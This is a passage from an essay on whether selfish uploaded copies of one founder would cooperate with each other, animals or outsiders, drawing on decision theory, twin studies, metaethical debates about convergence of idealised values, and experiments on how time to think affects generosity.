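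If Beth gives nine times out of ten regardless, Ada profits from her but has no selfish reason to give anything back.

Lewis states the same condition differently. He averages Ada's confidence that Beth will match her if she takes the money and her confidence that Beth will match her if she leaves it. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the money when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With his amounts, the threshold is 50.05%, so evidential reasoning can favour leaving the money even if Beth is only a poor replica of Ada. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the threshold is two thirds.

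For new copies in identical rooms, *p* − *q* is 1. It falls as they diverge, though lost memories matter less here than they would to someone who cares about others in proportion to their similarity. Oesterheld imagines near-copies, one of whom has forgotten a childhood event while another is better at basketball. They would still very probably decide alike, because neither difference affects how they think about the game. Two of the founder's copies might share no memories after ten thousand years and still reason about donation games in the same way. But if Beth reads Lewis a week after the copying and is convinced, she will keep her money whatever Ada does. Once Ada learns this, *p* − *q* is zero, even though the two are still alike in nearly every other way.

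Ada also cannot profit by making an exception for herself. She might like the rule "everyone gives except Ada", but if Beth reasons the same way, she will choose "everyone gives except Beth", and neither will give.

Knowing too much about the other player also undermines this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each of them, with near-perfect accuracy, how the others will choose. Each player then learns nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she defects. Human players may behave a little like this. In experiments Oesterheld cites, participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know. Evidential reasoning would explain this pattern, though the usual explanation is irrationality. Oesterheld doubts that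 people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

Copies who have lived side by side for centuries will know each other's habits well. If Ada has watched Beth give or refuse ten thousand times, she will learn almost nothing about Beth from her own next choice. Correlation between their choices is therefore most useful just after copying or when they have lost touch. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects uploads to take reasoning from their own choices to their copies' choices more seriously than humans do, because someone really could make 19 copies of a woman and have them all play the game. But he thinks it may matter little in practice, partly because people have more ordinary reasons to cooperate.

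### Cooperation that needs no correlation

The simplest of these is that Ada and Beth will meet again. Suppose each gives until the other refuses, and then never gives again. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. If Ada always gives, she can expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. If she refuses now, she gets *b* and nothing afterwards. Always giving is at least as good when *w* is at least *c*/*b*, which is again one third for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Lewis could accept this argument, because Ada's choice now affects what Beth does later. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2004) applies the point to Newcomb's problem and concludes that one should leave the thousand if the game will be repeated an indefinite number of times, but take it if the game is played only once.

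For copies with millions of years ahead of them, *w* is usually close to 1. The argument is weaker for a copy that knows when it will end. If Ada runs for one afternoon to finish a job and knows she will then be shut down, she has no future dealings to protect.

Because of reputation, the same reasoning applies even to copies who will never meet twice. If Ada cheats Beth, the other 998 copies may hear of it and refuse to deal with her. Her expected loss depends on the chance that they find out, which may be very high in a society that keeps good records.

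Uploads could also inspect each other's minds. Before deciding, Beth might run a test copy of Ada in the same situation to see whether it gives, though this raises serious questions about how Beth treats the copy. Ada would then have an ordinary causal reason to be the sort of person who gives, because her character affects Beth's decision. If each gives only after checking that the other will, the process might never end, because each check depends on the other. Oesterheld notes research showing that computer programs able to read each other's code can sometimes avoid this loop and cooperate. But an upload would be far harder to read than a short program, and Ada might edit herself after the inspection.

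All these supports also work between strangers, if each has something the other wants. An unrelated trader with useful hardware could earn Ada's cooperation as easily as Beth could. But the outsiders in the thought experiment, such as animals and people who never uploaded, cannot reward Ada for helping them or punish her for refusing, so repeated dealing gives her no reason to help.

### Binding the copies in advance

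Unlike Ada and Beth, the founder can settle how the two copies will behave before either exists. Suppose the first copy to reach some hardware could take 10 units, while sharing would give each copy 6. A founder who may turn out to be either copy would prefer that they share, so she has a selfish reason to bind them both to sharing.

Oesterheld describes a similar case in which a trustworthy being tells you that tonight it will copy you atom by atom, and that tomorrow you and your copies will play a donation game for large sums. It leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis. Even if you reason causally and care nothing for your copies, you should read the book, because what you do to yourself today affects all of them. You could also commit yourself to act, in every later situation, as you would now want yourself to act. This commitment would not cover copies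 who already exist, since you can no longer affect how they were made.

In the donation game, binding the copies in advance supports cooperation under much weaker conditions than correlation does. If the founder is equally likely to end up as the giver or the receiver, a rule that the giver must give is worth (*b* − *c*)/2 to her on average. This is positive whenever the benefit *b* exceeds the cost *c*, even if the copies later have nothing in common. With a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 1, a founder making a rule in advance would still tell her copies to give, whereas evidential reasoning would favor giving only if *p* − *q* were above about 0.91.

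A promise alone would not make the rule last, because Ada is better off breaking it once she has reached the hardware first. The founder could have the hardware enforce the rule, or she could edit her own motives before the scan so that every copy cares about the others' good as much as its own. Enforcement would leave the copies as selfish as before, while editing would make them altruistic towards each other but give them no reason to care about anyone else.

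Ada could also follow the rule without being forced, if she were what decision theorists call updateless. An updateless person does whatever she would earlier have committed herself to doing, even after learning something that makes it a bad deal for her. Suppose someone tosses a coin and will ask you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he will pay you $10,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on tails. Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin lands tails, paying just costs you $100. Oesterheld thinks you should still pay. By the same reasoning, Ada should share the hardware even though she now knows she got there first.

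The founder's reasoning resembles that of the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who both asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who in society they would be. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi thought people would maximise average welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. In both versions, people could turn out to be anyone in society, but the founder can only turn out to be one of her own copies.

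Suppose some hardware can either give Ada and Beth 6 units each and eight outsiders nothing, or give all ten 5 units each. The founder expects 6 units from the first arrangement and 5 from the second, so she binds her copies to the first. Harsanyi would reject her choice, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would expect only 1.2 units from the first arrangement and would choose the second. Rawls would also reject it, because the worst-off person gets nothing under the first arrangement and 5 units under the second.

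A selfish founder has no reason to put herself behind the wider veil and act as though she might have been one of the outsiders, because she knows that she will never wake up as one. An updateless founder could perhaps choose as she would have before she knew who she was. But self-interest would give her no guidance there, because she could not favour her own life without knowing which life was hers. If she took that position because it seemed fair, she would already have some concern for fairness.

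### Reasoners elsewhere in the universe

Oesterheld describes how cooperation could extend much further. Physics gives some reason to think that the universe is enormous, perhaps infinite, and contains many civilisations that will never be in contact. Some of their members may reason about cooperation much as we do but want different things. If we promote their values here when doing so sets back our own only slightly, that is evidence that they do the same for ours where they live.

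In his example, you care only about reducing suffering and live where little of it remains. You can reduce it slightly more, for a gain of 1 by your own values, or build a happy and artistic society, for a gain of 100 by the values of others far away. Somewhere else, someone who cares mainly about art may face the opposite choice, in a world full of art and misery. If the two of you think alike, you should each help the other's cause. Weak correlations can be enough because there are so many people involved. If your cooperation makes each of a billion distant people 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more to cooperate.

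This kind of cooperation could benefit outsiders who have nothing to offer. Nobody has to return help to the person who gave it, so a distant reasoner may help you even if you can't help her. Many distant reasoners might also care about animals, which would give the founder's copies a reason to treat animals well.

But the founder wants nothing that distant civilisations can provide. Oesterheld's exchange requires people to care about what happens in faraway parts of the universe. Someone who wants less suffering gains when a person in another galaxy prevents some. Ada wants her own life to go well, and nobody in another galaxy can improve it, so for her *b* is zero however many correlated strangers there are. She could gain only if she cared about people like herself wherever they are, or if she thought she might be living in a simulation run by somebody else.

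Paul Almond, whose work Oesterheld discusses, suggests that a civilisation could create many simulated worlds and treat their inhabitants kindly, to gain evidence that other civilisations do the same and that its own members, if simulated, are treated kindly too. This would give even a completely selfish founder a reason to be good to any minds her copies create, but not to animals or to humans who never uploaded. The argument also requires her to take seriously both the ideas that she is simulated and that her simulator reasons as she does.

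People with wider concerns than the founder's have reasons for doubt too. Their decisions might correlate only with those of close copies, who mostly want the same things anyway. Oesterheld thinks this unlikely, because people with very different values can use the same decision theory. It is also hard to know what distant civilisations want. And the argument gives a reason to help only those who would cooperate for the same sort of reason, which leaves out young children, animals and philosophers who agree with Lewis, unless other cooperators care about them. Oesterheld says he cares about all of them regardless. He distinguishes this from the altruism that superrationality supports, which he compares to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain behaving like a devout Catholic because it is dangerous not to.

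### What twins do

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that psychologists can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had identical twins (59 pairs) and fraternal twins (37 pairs), aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma with their own twin. They predicted that more closely related partners would cooperate more, and the identical twins did cooperate more often. Twin type was also associated with how steadily the pairs cooperated.

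The result fits the idea that similar people cooperate, but superrationality need not be the reason. Twins keep dealing with each other after the experiment, and identical twins tend to be closer than fraternal twins. *Chinese Twin Children Reared Apart and Reunited* (Segal, Stohs and Evans, 2011) cites one formal study of twins who grew up apart, in which identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other as adults than fraternal twins did. Segal and Hershberger interpret their findings in evolutionary terms.

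The usual evolutionary explanation is Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative when *C* < *rB*. Here *C* is the helper's loss in reproductive success, *B* is the relative's gain, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is 1 for identical twins and on average one half for fraternal twins. The rule resembles the donation-game condition, with *r* in place of *p* − *q*, but it explains how a motive to help could have evolved. A twin with that motive may care about her sister for her sister's own sake, whereas a superrational player can cooperate without caring about the other player.

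Later studies using other measures give weaker evidence. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 adult twins in Spain how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10, that they would sacrifice their lives for their twin. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44, a small but statistically significant difference. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for each other. The difference between women, who averaged 8.21, and men, who averaged 7.14, was larger. All of these results are based on what twins said they would do, not on observed behavior.

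*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) describes a study in which 883 twins aged six and a half worked for themselves and then for their twin. Identical twins worked no harder for each other than fraternal twins did. Identical twins performed more alike than fraternal twins when working for themselves, but the correlations were similar in both groups when the twins worked for each other. This gives little support to the idea that being more alike makes two people more similarly generous, at least at that age.

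Adult identical twins resemble each other in some bargaining decisions. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes an experiment in which one player proposed how to split a sum and the other could accept or reject the offer. If the offer was rejected, neither got anything. The lowest offer that one identical twin would accept helped predict the lowest that the other would accept, but this was not true of fraternal twins. The result doesn't show that identical twins make the same choices. A newly made copy would be much more like her original than one twin is like the other, since twins have lived apart in separate bodies since birth.

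Closeness within a pair may reduce concern for other people. In a study that Segal and colleagues cite, identical twins aged 20 months responded less to strangers in need than fraternal twins did, and a later analysis found the same. The researchers consider this consistent with identical twins being more involved with each other than with anyone else. Toddlers are a poor guide to how minds would behave after a million years of reflection, but the founder's copies could be far more absorbed in each other than any twins.

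Suppose the copies follow a rule against cheating one another, and over a long period none of them ever breaks it. Ada, one of the copies, can then use 1 unit of her resources to spare an animal a month of pain. The animal can't do anything for her in return, the other copies will never find out, and the rule covers only copies. If she cares only about her own life, she will keep the unit. Someone who had seen only how she treated the other copies could not have predicted whether she would keep it.

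## Whether reflection brings different people to the same values

After millions of years of thinking, Ada may no longer be willing to let an animal suffer to save one unit of her resources. Many people expect that anyone who thought for long enough, and made no mistakes, would end up with good values. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse encountered this view when they circulated drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by their research organisation, Forethought, on how good the long-term future is likely to be. A surprising number of readers held that even a global dictator could have a good chance of making the future go very well, because under the right conditions he would work out what is valuable and come to want it. Ada, alone with her copies, is in much the same position as that dictator.

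### What a person would want after enough thought

A person's idealised values are what she would want if she had full information, clear thinking and long experience. The idea is attractive because people make mistakes about what they want. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it. Another man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away.

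The puppy's owner never wanted to please a machine, so the new fact only helps him get what he already wanted. The piano buyer has no facts wrong, but picturing the lives changes what he wants. Ada is more like the piano buyer, since she already knows that the animal is in pain. Correcting her factual errors might only make her better at looking after herself.

The best-known procedure for idealising values is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wanted to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on the wishes people shared and hold back where their wishes conflicted. Yudkowsky therefore did not need to assume complete agreement, but the machine would do little if people shared no wishes.

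The founder could apply the same procedure to herself, with nobody else taking part. The result would then depend heavily on the kind of person she wants to be. If she wants to be calmer and cleverer but no kinder, she may become both and still be an egoist.

### Reasons to expect agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that morality depends on agreement, because people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. He also thought we could have some confidence that they would. A comment in MacAskill's draft notes, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, quotes Smith on both claims. The second needs separate support, because if fully rational people would disagree, the first implies only that nobody has reasons of this kind. Smith's evidence for the second came mostly from experience, since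 moral arguments often persuade people.

That kind of agreement might not help the animal. All fully rational people could agree that each person should look after herself. Ada and Beth would then hold the same view, but each would still want the sunny room for herself. Anyone who expects reflection to end selfishness has to show that people would agree on impartial values.

Reflection might bring different people to the same values if there are moral facts to discover. Mathematicians with different hunches end up accepting the same proofs, and people who investigate right and wrong might also come to agree. In MacAskill's favourite version of this idea, anyone who experiences certain states sees that they are good, and if she also wants to do the right thing, she sees that the right thing is to bring about more of them. Ada would seek out such states for her own sake, and this could lead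 her out of selfishness if she already wanted to do the right thing. But she may not want to, in which case she could agree that bliss is good and arrange more of it only for herself. MacAskill adds that he is almost certainly wrong about the underlying philosophy.

In the Forethought essay, he and Moorhouse consider what would happen if this view of experience were true and everyone were self-interested. People would all pursue the same wonderful states, and if total wellbeing is what matters, the world might turn out nearly as well as if they had been aiming at the good. However, the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours. A person might not survive becoming such a mind, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. An egoist has no reason to create a different mind to enjoy experiences she will never have.

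A more modest case for agreement is that human brains are much alike and many moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares is optimistic that different people would come to agree on values. He advises whoever builds the first superhuman AI not to impose their own values on the world. He thinks that if they do the job properly, it should not matter who they are, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning a set of values that people reach from many starting points. Soares guesses that his own idealised values would lead him to leave the choice to humanity.

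One commenter called the idea of a single attractor literally false, and another defended it. The defender granted that a Catholic and a hedonist now want very different worlds, but argued that Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection, so their idealised values might not conflict at all. A Catholic would presumably expect the hedonist to change instead. The defender expected a lot of agreement about whether it is wrong to enslave people, and less about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where everyone can choose for themselves.

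The critic compared moral views to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. The shared stretch doesn't show which line is its true continuation. Similarly, people who agree about familiar cases may have no agreed way to extend their views to unfamiliar ones.

The defender also argued that people can be mistaken about the rules of morality much as they can about the rules of chess. The critic replied that someone unsure of a chess rule can look it up, but someone unsure whether to care about the suffering of fish can learn everything there is to know about fish and still be unsure. Ada could be in the same position with her animal. More facts about its pain might move her, but they would not show that she had made an error.

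Nearly all humans also share a preference for themselves. People who reflect from that starting point could come to agree about slavery and still be fairly selfish.

### What present agreement shows

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is little evidence that they will agree in the far future, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will both build hospitals. But with enough power, the one who values pleasure might turn people into beings who feel uniform bliss and want hardly anything, which the other could regard as a disaster.

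Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Forethought essay describes how the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A lineage without rivals would face no such outside pressure.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. This comparison assumes nothing steers the walkers. If the ground everywhere slopes towards one lake, they will eventually meet there. The comparison therefore illustrates divergence but gives little reason to expect it.

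The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries might be evidence that reflection brings different people to the same values, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations. Modern values might have been less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China. Industrial societies may favour liberal values because those values help their economies, and countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. None of these causes would make the founder's copies more generous.

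Mistreated groups also won better treatment partly through protests and strikes. Chickens cannot protest or strike, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. The outsiders in the founder's world cannot pressure her copies either, even if some of them can speak, because the copies lose nothing by ignoring them.

### Clear-headed people with unusual wants

Like Smith, the philosopher David Sobel thinks idealised wants matter. According to *Should we expect moral convergence?*, he argues in *From Valuing to Value* that what is valuable depends on what people would want under ideal conditions. But he does not share Smith's hope of agreement, because he denies that different people would probably end up wanting the same things. What is valuable could then differ from one person to the next.

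Sharon Street has defended the possibility of fully consistent people with very odd values, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". One example is a man Parfit imagined, who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, knowing exactly how each would feel. Parfit thought this man irrational. In a 2009 paper, Street argued that once we imagine him in enough detail to make him fully consistent, he seems less like someone making a mistake and more like a very unfamiliar kind of creature. Another of her examples, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a fully consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer.

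The founder is much less strange than either of them. She can know everything about other people's lives. She can also consistently put herself first, because she accepts that others will do the same and does not claim that her pain matters more from everybody's point of view. If information and consistency would not change the man who ignores Tuesdays, they need not change her.

Street's examples show what is possible, not what is likely. Nobody is indifferent to Tuesdays, and few people are indifferent to a child crying in front of them. A human founder probably has some sympathy that she rarely uses, and getting to know other people's lives vividly might bring it out. Experiments on reflection give some idea of how often that happens. But someone still has to decide whether knowing other lives vividly is part of what makes a person's values ideal.

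### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith asks why an ideal self should have a vivid imagination or strong empathy, or should decide calmly. On the view he is examining, things are valuable only if the ideal self would want them, so there is no independent truth about value that these traits could help people find. Requiring empathy is therefore already a value judgement. A more empathetic founder would probably be less selfish, but she could fairly object that whoever chose the procedure had assumed the conclusion.

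One of Carlsmith's examples fits her especially well. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists. He knows that it would do the same to him, and that afterwards he would think the book had shown him a better way to live. For now, he regards it as something like brainwashing. It is hard to say whether his ideal self should have read it.

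The founder could ask the same question about a novel that turns egoists into altruists. Both readers would approve of the change afterwards, so we can't tell from their approval which of them improved. If reflection means changing in ways one endorses, whether a change counts as reflection can depend on whether the earlier or the later self must endorse it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they think. The obvious candidate is full information, but the same facts and experiences may lead to different values if they come in a different order. Someone who knew everything might also be too alien to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This version says the patterns are a bit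 like happiness but admits that he cannot explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith.

Another way is to go by the person's present attitudes to reflection. But people are often torn about how to reflect, and someone who treated her present attitudes as final could never find out that she had chosen badly. The founder, for example, might rule out every book and friendship that could make her generous. We could instead go by the attitudes the person would have after being idealised, but this is circular, and far too many procedures would pass. Even brainwashing could pass, because a skilled brainwasher who made a man care only about paperclips could also make him grateful for it.

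Carlsmith allows that many reflection procedures might still lead to similar values. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. But he concludes that people cannot simply leave their values to an ideal self, because they have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to. The founder could selfishly choose to listen only to selves who had stayed selfish.

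### Convergence on different views of ethics

In his draft notes, MacAskill gives a more general argument against expecting agreement. He considers three views of what morality is.

- On the idealised preference view, what is valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection. MacAskill thinks those wants depend heavily on the details of a particular brain. Small differences would also matter enormously to a civilisation with very advanced technology. A universe built for pleasure would look very different from one built to satisfy preferences, and it would also matter whether digital minds counted.
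- On internalist moral realism, there are moral truths, and anyone who believes one is motivated by it. Human preferences were shaped by the fact that higher intelligence developed in monkeys and not in bees, lobsters or tigers. MacAskill thinks it would be very lucky if they happened to be close enough to the truth for humans to reach it.
- On externalist moral realism, there are moral truths, but people can believe them without being motivated. They might all learn the truth and carry on as before.

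MacAskill also considers objections to his own argument. Rational people might be drawn to moral truth as strongly as they are to mathematical truth, in which case their starting points would not matter. Or idealisation might for some reason push everyone in the same direction. MacAskill finds this hard to square with the idealised preference view. Anyone who insists on a single correct way to idealise brings back the kind of objective standard that the view was meant to avoid.

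*Should we expect moral convergence?* also discusses the argument that, because extremely good ways of arranging matter are a minute fraction of all possible ways, expecting one of them takes extraordinary evidence. MacAskill is not persuaded. Before someone deals a pack of cards, the odds against any particular order are astronomical, yet a glance at the cards makes people confident of the order. And if God announced that the universe had been made as good as possible, nobody would be nearly as surprised as those odds suggest they should be.

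The argument from the three views is weaker for human founders than for bees, because two human founders start with very similar evolved preferences. Even if those preferences are far from the moral truth, both lineages could converge by making the same mistake. MacAskill's point about advanced technology also sets a very demanding standard, since two civilisations that both cared about everyone would fail it if they disagreed about which pleasures are best. But Ada only has to come to think that the animal's pain matters. MacAskill's point about externalism applies to her more directly, since we already know of people who understand what morality requires of them and do not care.

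He and Moorhouse take the argument further in the Forethought essay. They ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what is good and also want to promote the good, whatever it turned out to be. A woman who helps the poor only because she cares about them does not meet the second condition, which requires her to be willing to do something else if she learned that it was better.

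If there are moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to strike most people as weird and even alien. People who learned them might not act on them. If believing them is enough to make people act, people might avoid learning them, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If there are no moral truths, two people who became convinced that only pleasure matters would share the same values only if they also agreed on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

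They also allow that some people might stay self-interested. Even if superintelligent advisers all agreed about what is good, a selfish person would ask them only how to get more of what she wants. Other people might care about morality and still reject the results of reflection. A woman buying a birthday present for her partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, she could no longer justify putting him before anyone else, but few people in her position would cancel the present for that reason.

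This doubt applies less to the founder's copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of reflection may not persuade her in an afternoon, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The copies have millions of years, so they can do the reflection themselves if they want to, rather than being told its conclusions.

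In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in the essay, then settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. These estimates are one person's judgements, and the essay's optimism rests more on trade between people with different values than on their coming to agree.

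MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible that humans would converge with each other while aliens and AIs would not. They think similar brains are not enough to bring people to such a narrow target, and anything in the world strong enough to do so would probably work on aliens too. So they think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or a reasonably high share of humans, aliens and AIs do. But this reasoning depends on the target being very narrow. Ordinary human sympathy might be enough for people to roughly agree that other people's suffering matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting as though convergence is broad, mainly because good actions would achieve more in that case, but this is not evidence that it is broad.

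In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai lists six possibilities and does not claim to know which is true. They have different implications for the founder.

| Dai's possibility | Where reflection leads | The founder's selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover and follow them | Similar values almost everywhere | It disappears, unless people ought to be selfish |
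| There are such facts, but the part of the mind that responds to them does not have full control | Shared moral values alongside personal ones | Some of it may remain |
| There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn drives and vague feelings into consistent preferences | Different values, reached by a correct method | It may well remain if it was strong to begin with |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles in one place | Stable values for each person | It depends on her psychology |
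| Reflection depends on small things, such as a cup of coffee or the order of the arguments | Different values even for the same person | Some copies may keep it while others lose it |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | No shared standard for making decisions | Nobody could show that it was irrational |

Very different founders would be sure to end up with similar values only if most civilisations discover and follow facts about value. Agreement within one lineage would not show that civilisations do this, since identical copies should also agree if each person's reflection merely settles on one set of values.

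Dai says his list is about what to value and leaves out cooperation, so he does not count beings who merge their preferences in some grand bargain. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?*, a later post, replies that values and cooperation are hard to separate in practice. In its example, two AIs both decide not to occupy many star systems, but for different reasons, and one may simply have struck a kind of bargain with others.

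The uncertainty also affects whether people should try to change society's long-term values now, for example by getting people to care more about animals. Like the choice of founder, such campaigns matter more in the long run if final values depend on starting values. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, thought it far-fetched that they would work and argued that success would not be particularly desirable anyway. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, is more hopeful and calls spreading beneficial values promising.

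### Thought that solves a problem and thought that changes the thinker

All these arguments assume that the copies will spend some of their time thinking about what to value, which they might not do. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes long thought that solves a particular problem from long thought that changes the thinker's values. Ten copies of him might each spend a week on ten theorems and send back proofs or counterexamples. A week of mathematics would hardly change them, and a colleague could check their work. It would be harder to tell whether a copy who thought about morality for ten thousand years had discovered something or merely become a different sort of person.

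Armstrong thinks that following such a copy's advice makes value drift very likely. He suggests judging such a plan by how long the thinking lasts, what sort of problem it is about, and how much the copies are allowed to report back. But these criteria do not show which changes in values are bad. The founder could not stop being selfish without changing in some way, and if she became kind after ten thousand years, her later self might see progress where her earlier self would have seen drift.

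Time and intelligence are therefore not enough to make someone less selfish. Ada could spend a million years on mathematics, music and better hardware, and use what she learned to make her own life longer and more pleasant. To become less selfish by reflection, she would have to ask what is worth wanting and be willing to change her values in response. A person who is content with her values has little reason to do that, although over a million years some copies might try it out of boredom or curiosity.

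The founder could also test where such thinking leads before committing to it. She could start many copies in slightly different moods, give them the same arguments in different orders, and let some think for a week and others for ten thousand years. Before reading their conclusions, she could check how closely they agreed. If they disagreed widely, she would have reason to think that incidental details, such as her mood at the start, affected the outcome. If they agreed closely, she would know that her own reflection tends to reach the same conclusions.

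## Evidence on whether thought, age and power change generosity

Nobody can run a person's reflection a thousand times and compare the outcomes, as the founder could with hers. Researchers have instead measured how people treat others after ten more seconds of thought, after a class on ethics, in old age, or after gaining control over other people's money. None of them studied anything like Ada's choice about the animal, and applying their results to her requires a lot of extrapolation.

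### Ten more seconds of thought

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported ten studies with economic games and found that people who decided faster cooperated more. They explained that most people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, where people meet again and can punish cheats. Someone who stops to think may notice that an anonymous game played once offers no such rewards, and keep the money. If that is right, long reflection could make Ada less generous to the animal, since she will never need anything from it and has millions of years to notice this.

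In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments with 3,596 participants. Each participant joined an anonymous group of four, received $4 or the local equivalent, and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each dollar put in returned only 50 cents to each member, including the giver. If all four gave everything, each left with $8. If one kept her $4 while the others gave theirs, she left with $10 and they left with $6. Half the participants had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long.

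The hurried participants gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who waited, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the hurried group had given 8.6 points more. However, 65.9% of the hurried participants in the new data missed the deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone who had broken the time rules, as the 2012 analysis had done, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more. But fast deciders tend to give more anyway, so removing the slow ones from the hurried group leaves it with more than its share of generous people, even if the deadline changed nobody's mind. Bouwmeester and colleagues think this explains the gap, though they accept that including people who missed the deadline can hide part of a real effect.

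Later studies continued to disagree about whether intuition favours cooperation. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, ran what they considered better tests and again found that it does. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) reports the reverse from an experiment with about 1,600 people, in which those with a five-second limit contributed 6.20 on average and those who had to wait contributed 6.50.

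Across 82 cooperation experiments with 29,315 participants, pushing people towards intuition raised contributions by about 2 percentage points. Most of that came from six experiments that told participants to trust emotion over reason, which may have hinted at what the experimenters wanted. Without those six, the effect is about 1 point and could be due to chance. Ada's position is closer to games in which one person divides money and the other must accept the split. In 60 experiments of that kind, with more than 12,000 people, the average effect was almost exactly zero. The newest meta-analysis, in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), concludes that intuition mainly favours self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially when that is risky for themselves), and to dislike having less than someone else.

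An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different people, and there is some evidence that it does. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, had 102 people make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. One choice was between taking 95 and leaving the stranger 18, or taking 85 and leaving 21. Some choices had a two-second limit, some came after a ten-second wait, and the rest had no time constraint. The more selfish half of the participants became more selfish when hurried and less selfish after a wait. The more generous half became more generous when hurried and perhaps slightly less generous after a wait, though that change was not statistically significant. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, found a similar pattern in pooled data from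 5,232 people. Slower decisions went with more cooperation among people who cared little about others, and with less cooperation among people who cared more.

Chen and Krajbich's explanation makes that result less encouraging for a selfish founder. They treat a choice as a running tally of evidence that stops when it reaches one of two finishing lines. A person who usually chooses selfishly starts her tally closer to the selfish line. This head start often decides her choice when she is in a hurry, because the lines are close together, but it counts for less when she has more time and the lines are further apart. With unlimited time it would make no difference, and she would always choose what she prefers. On this account, thinking for longer corrects a habit without changing the preference, so a founder who reflected for a million years might get all the benefit in the first minute.

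*Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson, 2025) offers a different mechanism. Participants had to move the mouse over each person's payoff to see it. When they had 1.5 seconds and complete control over the outcome, they failed to look at both amounts about 60% of the time, compared with about 6% when they had ten seconds. Time pressure made people favour the information that suited their dispositions, so selfish people looked mainly at their own payoff and chose more selfishly. The effect on choices was small, and the final sample of 200 left out more than half of the people recruited, many of whom had failed basic checks.

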